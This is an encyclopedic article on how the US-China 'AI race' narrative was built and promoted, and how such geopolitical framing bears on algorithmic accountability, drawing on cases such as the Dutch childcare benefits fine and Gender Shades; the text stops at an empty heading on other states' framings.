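# Geopolitical framings of AI competition and algorithmic accountability research

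## What a geopolitical frame is and what algorithmic accountability research studies

Governments, companies and commentators often describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest between nations, especially the United States and China. In this view, the country with the most capable AI will gain economic and military power over the others, so anything that slows a country's developers helps its rivals. Algorithmic accountability research studies who has to answer when an automated system wrongly flags a family for fraud or rejects a job applicant, to whom they must answer, and what happens to them if their answer is inadequate. Both subjects matter when governments decide how much to demand of the companies and agencies that build and use AI.

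### Frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that defines the problem, who causes it and what to do about it. In *Framing*, a communication studies paper, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to a text's audience. His example was American news about the Cold War, in which reporters treated civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

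Wording alone can have large effects. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options by the number of deaths (400 people will die, or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies), support for the certain option fell to 22 per cent. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because people also bring their own beliefs to what they read.

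A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first. Hardly any of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so news coverage seldom treated it as an option.

The race narrative, in which states are competing for a decisive lead in AI and losing would be disastrous, is a frame in this sense. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". In this frame, falling behind is the problem, China's plans and resources are the cause, and winning is the remedy. People who share the frame can still disagree strongly about how to win. But it has no obvious place for questions such as whether a welfare agency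 should use a risk score at all.

### Securitisation

Some frames go further and present an issue as a matter of survival. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, the central figures of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies, define it as a successful speech act through which a political community comes to treat something as an existential threat to a thing it values, and that makes it possible to call for urgent and exceptional measures (quoted in Stritzel, 2007). A speech act is an utterance that does something as well as describing something. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the philosopher J. L. Austin's examples of saying "I do" at a wedding and naming a ship.

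Securitisation requires a speaker with authority, a threat to something valued, an audience and an exceptional measure. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, identifies all four in France's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. President François Hollande told the French that their country was at war with an army of jihadists who had attacked it because it was a country of liberty. He announced immediate border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces controversial new powers at home. If the audience had rejected his case, it would have been only a "securitising move", a failed attempt at securitisation.

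Securitisation theorists study how leaders and audiences come to treat a danger as one that ordinary politics cannot handle, and that danger may be real. E-IR states that these theorists do not dispute that the Islamic State group existed or that it coordinated attacks in Europe. Similarly, someone who has securitised AI may still be right about China.

Securitisation theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, report wide agreement among scholars that the original formulation never settled who the audience is or what counts as its assent. They discuss the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support but obtained a formal mandate from Parliament. Whether the issue was securitised depends on whether one counts the public or Parliament as the audience.

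The same difficulty arises in applying the theory to AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitisation to artificial general intelligence (hypothetical AI with human-level ability across most tasks), treats visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a sign that securitisation has already succeeded. It suggests that abstract threats meet little resistance because few people have direct experience to judge them by. That may be right, but visa limits are weak evidence for it because governments can often impose them without asking the public. The limits show that officials acted, but not who agreed with them.

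Much talk about the AI race also stops short of securitisation. When the US government invited comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Amazon replied that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would do most for both the country's economy and its security. Amazon was appealing to security to support fairly ordinary commercial policy, without claiming there was an emergency.

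### AI nationalism

AI nationalism is the view that a nation should develop and control its own AI to serve its interests and values. The British technology investor Ian Hogarth popularised the term in *AI Nationalism* (2018). He predicted that progress in machine learning would destabilise relations between states by creating vast businesses while destroying millions of jobs, enabling new kinds of warfare, and eventually speeding up scientific research. He expected governments to respond by protecting their own companies, and the resulting arms race to make AI develop even faster. Hogarth said he meant "arms race" mostly figuratively, for a competition in which the value of what each side builds depends partly on its strength relative to the other. The term also covered a smaller, literal arms race in autonomous weapons and cyberattack.

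His essay lists nine things a state can do, roughly from the most to the least common at the time. It starts with paying for research and setting standards, moves on to becoming a major customer of domestic firms and blocking foreign takeovers, and ends with nationalisation. Hogarth expected states to make much more use of the measures near the bottom of the list. He was bothered by Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London laboratory, for £400 million in 2014. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it should even try to reverse it.

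Hogarth also predicted that the US government would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because it would care more about its position against China. This was wrong, as US authorities sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023. Concern about a foreign rival evidently isn't enough on its own to prevent domestic enforcement.

Hogarth was forecasting AI nationalism more than recommending it. He called nationalism "a dangerous path" and wanted AI to become a global public good eventually, although he favoured protective measures by smaller countries such as Britain in the meantime. Later writers have been more critical of the idea. Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, that American rhetoric about an AI arms race draws on old Western notions of civilisational superiority and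 on the "Yellow Peril", the racist image of Asian people as a menace to the West. She wrote that she was in no way defending the Chinese state's AI policies, and that concern about its use of AI for surveillance and repression was urgent. Her essay traces the origins of the rhetoric and does not try to settle whether China's capabilities are a threat. *AI Nationalism(s)*, a collection of essays the institute published in 2024, argues that national AI strategies' claims to serve the public good need checking because the strategies commit public money and push AI into sensitive areas of life.

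### Three claims that travel together

Statements about AI and the nation often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One geopolitical claim is that AI matters to national security. Few people on any side deny this, and it doesn't imply any particular view of regulation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) start from the security of American defence systems and conclude that AI in those systems must meet established safety thresholds. They argue that loosening the thresholds harms the national interest.

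Another claim is that states are racing. This is true only if governments are trying to overtake one another and coming second would leave them much worse off. A technology can be very important to security even if neither condition holds.

The remaining claim is that a nation's companies embody its values, so their success is the nation's success. Hogarth quotes an example from Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 US Senate hearing: "US tech companies key asset for America, break up strengthens Chinese companies." Hogarth's essay also contains reasons to doubt this claim. The multinational investor Naspers then held a third of the Chinese company Tencent, and Yahoo held 15 per cent of Alibaba. More than 4,000 Google employees protested against their company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

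The 2021 commission moved from one claim to another within a single report, calling the AI competition "also a values competition". A reader convinced by the evidence on cyberattack may come away believing that a particular firm deserves protection from its regulators, which that evidence does not support.

### The accountability relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, is about the institutions of the European Union, but its definition of accountability now dominates research on algorithms. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

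Under this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability. Accountability concerns past conduct, so consulting the public before a decision does not count. Some consequence has to be possible, but the forum need not punish anyone. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot impose a penalty but still get wrongs put right.

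Definitions of accountability differ in what they allow a forum to do. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, which gives the forum a right to punish an actor for failing to explain itself. Lindberg separates this from punishing the actor for what it did. An agency that gives a full and honest account of a discriminatory system has met its duty to explain, but it can still deserve a penalty for the discrimination.

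Algorithmic accountability applies the relation to people and organisations that build or use algorithmic systems. They must explain the algorithm, which is never itself the accountable party. Computers make this easy to forget. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, return to four obstacles that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs. People blame the computer as if it had made a choice. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data, makes all four obstacles worse.

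Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, think Bovens's pair needs a third party. A regulator that depends on companies to assess themselves tends over time to adopt the companies' priorities, so they want the affected public to hold the regulator to its task, mainly through the courts. Their model is environmental law. When a US agency relies on an environmental impact assessment to approve a project, opponents can sue on the ground that the assessment ignored an important effect or measured it badly. People harmed by algorithms can rarely bring a similar suit in the United States. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show "standing", which requires a concrete, particular injury that has happened or is imminent, but the harm an algorithm does is often a slightly lower chance of a good outcome for each person in a large group.

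### A benefits system in the Netherlands

For several years the Dutch tax administration, which pays childcare benefit, kept records of which applicants held a second nationality. The data protection authority said inspectors should not have used those records to decide whether to investigate families for fraud, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). According to the Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the administration also used the data for automatic classification in its risk system.

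The actor here was the minister of finance, who had presumably never worked with the risk system himself but headed the ministry responsible for it. The main forum was the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which addressed its decision to him. The duty to explain came from European data protection law, which requires organisations to have a legal basis for handling personal data. The ministry therefore had to show why it needed to know about second nationalities.

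The regulator's questions revealed that the records still covered more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, although the administration should have deleted them in January 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). In July 2020 the regulator called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". It found that the administration had not needed the data to assess applications, fight organised fraud or classify risk. The regulator's formal decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), fined the minister €2.75 million for this on 25 November 2021. Parliament was a second forum. The responsible state secretary wrote to the lower house that the fine was "very painful" and that she would not oppose it, according to the *Curaçao Chronicle* (2021). Mark Rutte's government had by then resigned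 over the wider benefits scandal.

Every part of Bovens's relation is present, yet the fine came almost eight years after the records should have been deleted. The relation leaves out the families. Parents can hardly contest the use of a second passport in a risk score they don't know exists, and a fine on a ministry does not by itself repay anyone. Researchers using the three-party version would ask what would have let those parents see the system's criteria in 2014 and press the regulator to act on them.

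### How researchers investigate algorithms

Kacianka and Pretschner trace the prominence of the term "algorithmic accountability" to a paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos on how reporters might investigate algorithms that affect people's lives. One way is to change the input and see how the output changes. Metcalf and colleagues describe German journalists who tested software that scored job applicants' personalities from video interviews and found that adding a bookcase to the background changed the scores significantly.

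This is a form of audit, a systematic test of a system's behaviour. The best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They ran 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from African and European countries through three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7 per cent, against at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The highest rate came from the American company IBM's program, but the rate for the Chinese company Face++ was almost as high, at 34.5 per cent, which is relevant to the idea that companies carry national values. These figures are historical and are no guide to current products.

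Other methods depend on what the developer writes down. Documentation records how a developer built a system, with which data and for which uses. In an algorithmic impact assessment, the developer or user works out likely harms in advance. Metcalf and colleagues stress that in both methods the developer does most of the recording and so decides what to record, and that a company that could be liable for harms it knew about has a reason not to look for them. Legal duties help only if organisations carry them out. In 2022 the Dutch regulator fined the tax administration again, this time over a fraud blacklist. The infringements summarised in the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) include the administration's failure to involve its data protection officer properly in the impact assessment.

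Litigation can force disclosure where requests fail. Ride-hailing drivers used European data protection law to make Uber and Ola reveal data about the drivers' earnings, work assignments and suspensions. A Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a different system for detecting welfare fraud, in large part because the system lacked transparency. The authorities had used it only in poor neighbourhoods. American plaintiffs have had more difficulty. When Black video makers sued YouTube for restricting their content, the court dismissed their claims, and Metcalf and colleagues argue that nobody could properly test the claims without documentation of the flagging system.

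Researchers have limited knowledge of how well these methods work. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They found no shared measures of accountability, and in most of the studies the researchers argued for a mechanism without measuring its effect. That makes it hard to say how much a society loses when it gives up one of these mechanisms.

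### Where a geopolitical frame acts on the relation

A geopolitical frame can change who the actor answers to. Suppose the Dutch government had presented its risk system as a defence against hostile foreign networks and put a security agency in charge of reviewing it. The ministry would still have answered to a forum, but one with different expertise and less reason to care about a parent's complaint. Khlaaf and Myers West claim that something similar has happened with military AI in the United States. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used a supposed arms race to take over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic bodies. Their argument concerns defence and critical infrastructure, and extending it to welfare or hiring would require separate evidence.

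A geopolitical frame can also change what an actor must disclose. *High vs. Low AGI* notes that security establishments have unusual powers to classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme. Once a government classifies a system's criteria, auditors have less to test and plaintiffs have less to cite.

A frame can also change which harms count. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that security language turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. In those terms, the harm from a discriminatory risk score will usually look small next to losing to a rival, so regulators keep their legal powers but find them harder to use.

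Security concerns can also create forums. Hogarth records the growing use of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can review and block foreign purchases of American companies. Companies have to explain themselves to the committee, and the consequences are severe. But the committee considers whether a foreign owner would endanger national security, so it has no reason to ask how a company's software treats the people it scores.

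## How the American narrative of a race with China was built

The American race narrative took shape between 2017 and 2025. Officials, executives and investors presented it to different audiences, usually while asking for something. By 2025 they no longer agreed on the goal of the race.

### China's plan and its American readers

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), some Americans concluded that China saw AI as a competition, and observers began trying to work out which country was ahead. The Allen Institute, for example, compared the two countries' scientific papers. Such counts can measure which country publishes more, but not whether either government is trying to overtake the other.

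American organisations soon used the plan in their own arguments. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said that the contest would matter at least as much as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

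In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The following year the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

The phrase "AI arms race" spread quickly. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding reported in 2018 that a Google search for it found more than 50,000 results, compared with fewer than 300 before 2016. Search counts are a rough measure, but a rise this large probably reflects a real increase in use. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were already warning that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They accepted that this rhetoric also reflected real changes, since research groups were competing for a small number of talented people and China had announced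 ambitious goals.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The commission, formed in 2018, combined these warnings into a policy programme. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and other technology executives sat on it. In its 2021 final report, the commission told the president and Congress that the country was not sufficiently prepared, and that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman has criticised the premises behind these recommendations.

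The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which was less than a fivefold increase. The commission may have had more influence through its people. The magazine *WIRED* traced the key work on the 2022 chip controls to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford before working at the commission. Schmidt also founded a successor body, the Special Competitive Studies Project. It called the years to 2030 "the critical window for shaping the future", which gave the United States the same deadline as the Chinese plan.

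### The chip controls of 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Until then most proposals had been about strengthening American AI, whereas these controls were meant to slow China down.

According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policymakers in 2021 and 2022 worried at first that anyone might misuse advanced AI. They then came to focus on China as an "authoritarian" state that might misuse AI and might also reach AGI first, gaining "unspecified advantages" from it. The remedy was to help American companies pursue AGI and to hold China back.

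It is unclear how much AGI influenced the original decision. Transformer reports that the controls came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. But it also reports that senior officials grew increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, about a month after the controls. Three ideas then became popular in Washington: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. These ideas probably do more to explain why the administration kept the policy than why it adopted it.

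### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest public version of the argument in his widely read June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the essay as a main example of the "dominance doctrine". In rough outline, the doctrine is that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress speeds up sharply, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its better AI to develop new weapons and defences, until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself.

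Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could be decisive, and that the military advantage it gave would hold even against nuclear deterrents. "The free world's very survival is at stake," he wrote. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing infrastructure and power supply. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return. He also thought a lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe.

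Aschenbrenner was partly describing a race he expected to happen. He wrote that China would be formidable "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes in the race to AGI". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that he seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war in the meantime and that the US government would care about safety once it had won.

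Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a related proposal in the same year for a coalition of democracies to build AI quickly while denying its rivals key chips. Authoritarian states could then accept the coalition's terms in return for a share of the economic benefits, or face its stronger armies.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to bring China close to the best American systems. Some commentators, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, had earlier used the same comparison to describe China's reaction in 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from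 Google's DeepMind, beat the world's top Go player.

People drew different lessons from R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said it proved the president right to revoke an order that had "hamstrung" American companies. Amodei used it to argue for stricter chip controls. Povolny (2025) reports in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* that Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a company that sells software to the military, said on a call with Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Before these reactions, on the day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, another military supplier, had taken out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan.

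The government then invited comments on a national AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked the country in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

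The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of infrastructure, pressure against state AI laws, and more government purchasing of AI, especially by the Pentagon. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, says the plan portrays AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

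### From the first AGI to the most customers

By then the administration had largely changed what it meant by winning. Several of its officials did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the set of products needed to run AI, including chips, data storage and models.

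This reverses the case for chip controls. Every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival if the aim is to reach AGI first, but if the aim is for the world to use American technology, refusing a sale leaves the customer to a Chinese chipmaker. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own chips. Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

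Commercial pressure probably contributed to the change. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls, and that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

The US government later allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. That is true if the race is to AGI, but Sacks defines it as a race for market share, and selling the chips is part of that. A race for market share also has no clear end, because a customer who buys American technology this year can switch to a Chinese supplier later. The Action Plan's language of a single, overwhelming victory fits the older goal of AGI much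 better.

### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked at how such ideas appeared in Congress. The study covers about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach listed the witnesses and their affiliations, then marked relevant passages, most about three lines long, and grouped them by theme.

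Leach found three shared understandings of AI, one of which was that it has tremendous potential benefits. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat about current systems.

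Another was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal did not expect a pause in development.

Leach calls the last of these beliefs AI nationalism, using the term more broadly than Hogarth did. It holds that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Dally spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China was making its AI reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy. In Leach's view, these beliefs narrow the choices senators consider, because future benefits seem to outweigh present harms, slowing down seems impossible and strict rules seem un-American.

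The quotations show that senators and executives talked in similar ways, but they are weaker evidence for Leach's claim that the ideas came from industry. Leach writes that technology industry witnesses linked unfettered AI to American values and that senators then took up the link. The example from Coons, however, comes from the first hearing, while the industry statement about Chinese rules comes from the fifth. Senator Cory Booker also used the genie metaphor two hearings before Dally did. The senators may have picked up these ideas from industry elsewhere, or both groups may have used phrases that were already common.

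The study also overstates how much the industry dominated the witness list. Leach says participants "overwhelmingly" represent the technology industry, and in one passage counts ten of sixteen. The appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels eight of them as technology industry alone. Thirteen have a current or past technology label, but these include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a call for a pause in AI development, and a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives.

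Leach coded the material alone and does not report how often each theme came up. Only two of the quoted passages name China. In one, Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia AI, held China up as an example of too much regulation and warned the senators against adopting its "state-driven approach". Zuckerberg had made the more usual argument in his 2018 testimony, that China was dangerous because its companies faced different rules and could move ahead of American ones. Both men concluded that the United States should regulate lightly.

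### Who promoted the race, and what they gained

Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell about how the technology industry has used the race with China to advance its policy agenda. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites *When the chips are down*, a paper by the same four people, to support its statement that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

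The table sets out several of the promoters that Transformer names. The gains for Anthropic and Nvidia are inferences from what each company sells.

| Promoter | What it asked for | What it gained or stood to gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Palantir | More Pentagon spending on AI | Government contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | A $249 million defence contract in 2022 |
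| OpenAI | Data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules | Cheaper growth and more sales |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips for China | Chinese competitors with less computing power |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chips | More customers abroad |
| Aschenbrenner | A trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy | A hedge fund, reportedly above $1.5 billion, investing in chips, energy and data centres |

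Under Biden, many of the organisations involved were research bodies that feared AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded two of them, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also funded a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies, and gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer discloses in the article that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

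Under Trump, investors and companies close to the White House had more influence. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, came from Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Companies and their allies also cited competition with China when campaigning against particular bills, such as California's SB 1047 on safety testing.

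According to the AI Now Institute, the idea of an AI race with China went from an occasional talking point to an institutionalised position as industry, the military and government set up joint initiatives around it. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute who once worked at Google, called the idea "a really convenient narrative" because it implied that accountability, or a pause to consider ethics, would get in the way of winning.

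This evidence shows that the promoters had access and reasons to speak, but it is much less clear that their words caused the policies. Palantir might have won its contracts anyway, because its software was useful or because the Pentagon had reached its own view of China. Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed writing on an "AI cold war" and found that the framing comes largely from state actors and policy experts who see AI as both a civilian and a military technology. If they are right, companies took advantage of a fear that security officials already had.

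### Interest and truth

People who profit from a claim may still be right. Transformer grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says some probably believe what they say while others may be inflating the threat. Matheny worked on catastrophic risk before he worked on chip controls, which suggests his concern was sincere. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that Washington's strategy rests on an incomplete picture, but he accepts that the competition and the risks are real.

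Companies' interests also differ. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a September 2025 event where Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, whose company AMD makes such chips, agreed with controls on the most advanced ones but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Each executive's position suited their own company, but that does not help decide which policy would be better for the United States.

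A speaker's self-interest matters more when the audience cannot check what the speaker claims to know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in 2022 that the United States built many of its nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed that first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union was ahead. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project also deserved suspicion, since it came with a request for billions of dollars.

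Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The most dangerous fiction*, a 2026 chapter. He concludes that the idea of China racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if he is right about where the narrative came from, whether it is true depends on what China is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because a secret programme would look much the same from outside. The paper also warns that China might start racing if it came to believe the United States already was.

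### A rival with a single will

American speakers often describe China as if it had one mind. OpenAI's comments describe the Communist Party as "determined" to overtake America, and Aschenbrenner expected it to wake up to AGI. In 2018 FBI director Christopher Wray called China a "whole-of-society" threat. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, instead describes a pluralistic society with competing interests and plenty of internal debate.

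Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it shows how the race narrative could weaken the Chinese officials and researchers whom Americans worried about safety would most want to succeed.

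Another common contrast is between "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI. OpenAI contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built by the Communist Party. Schmidt said in 2021 that AI should have American values, and gave opposition to discrimination as an example. The political difference is real, but the labels describe the government of the country where a company is based. They are little help in judging whether the company's product discriminates, as the similar results for IBM and Face++ in *Gender Shades* suggest, so the product still has to be tested.

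### The charge of anti-Chinese prejudice

In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney extends the 2021 essay's argument about the "Yellow Peril" to American news coverage, and adds that presenting the US and China as opposed civilisations makes cooperation look impossible. One journalist, for example, traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of Chinese citizens' "docility". In 2023 US Air Force general Richard Moore suggested that American military AI would be more ethical because America is "a Judeo-Christian society".

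McInerney also compares the race narrative with that of the 1980s, when many Americans feared Japanese technology in similar terms. Japan was a democracy and a military ally, so opposition to authoritarian rule could not explain the fear. In 1982 two Detroit car workers beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman whom they linked to Japanese competition.

The comparison is good evidence that such prejudice exists and can become part of a technological rivalry, but it does not show how much of today's concern about China comes from prejudice. McInerney collected articles through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 and selected the relevant ones, so the sample cannot show how typical these examples are. Some policies do treat Chinese people as extensions of the Chinese state, whatever the motive. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed denying Chinese nationals visas for graduate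 study in science and technology. One of them, Tom Cotton, compared admitting such students to letting Soviet scientists into American laboratories.

### Effects on scientists of Chinese origin

The clearest harm came from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to counter Chinese espionage. It led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Several prosecutions failed, including that of MIT professor Gang Chen, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 per cent of all defendants were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove bias, because a programme aimed at Chinese espionage might be expected to charge many people with ties to China. The magazine's finding that the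 initiative had expanded to include cases with any connection to China is more damaging.

Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). They found general fear and anxiety, which led scientists to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. They also found a steady rise in the number of such scientists moving back to China, based on the affiliations listed on 2.3 million scientific papers. Better jobs in China could explain some of those moves, so the survey is more direct evidence of fear.

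The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, ran their own investigations into grant holders' undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports that after the investigations began, scientists who had previously collaborated with China published less in the life sciences and their work had less impact. In interviews with 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage, most said the investigations had harmed their research. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. According to *Pandora's Box*, the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

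These programmes were about espionage and undisclosed foreign ties across the sciences, and they began before the AI race became a regular part of American policy. They show what can happen when a government treats researchers as possible agents of a rival, but they do not measure the effect of talk about an AI race.

Evidence from computer science is thinner. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had entered American academia since 2018, which the study takes as confirmation that the tensions had done damage, especially to older professors. But it also reports that their number had grown by around 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a group doubles in a little over seven years, so about half its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

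## How China, Europe and other states frame AI

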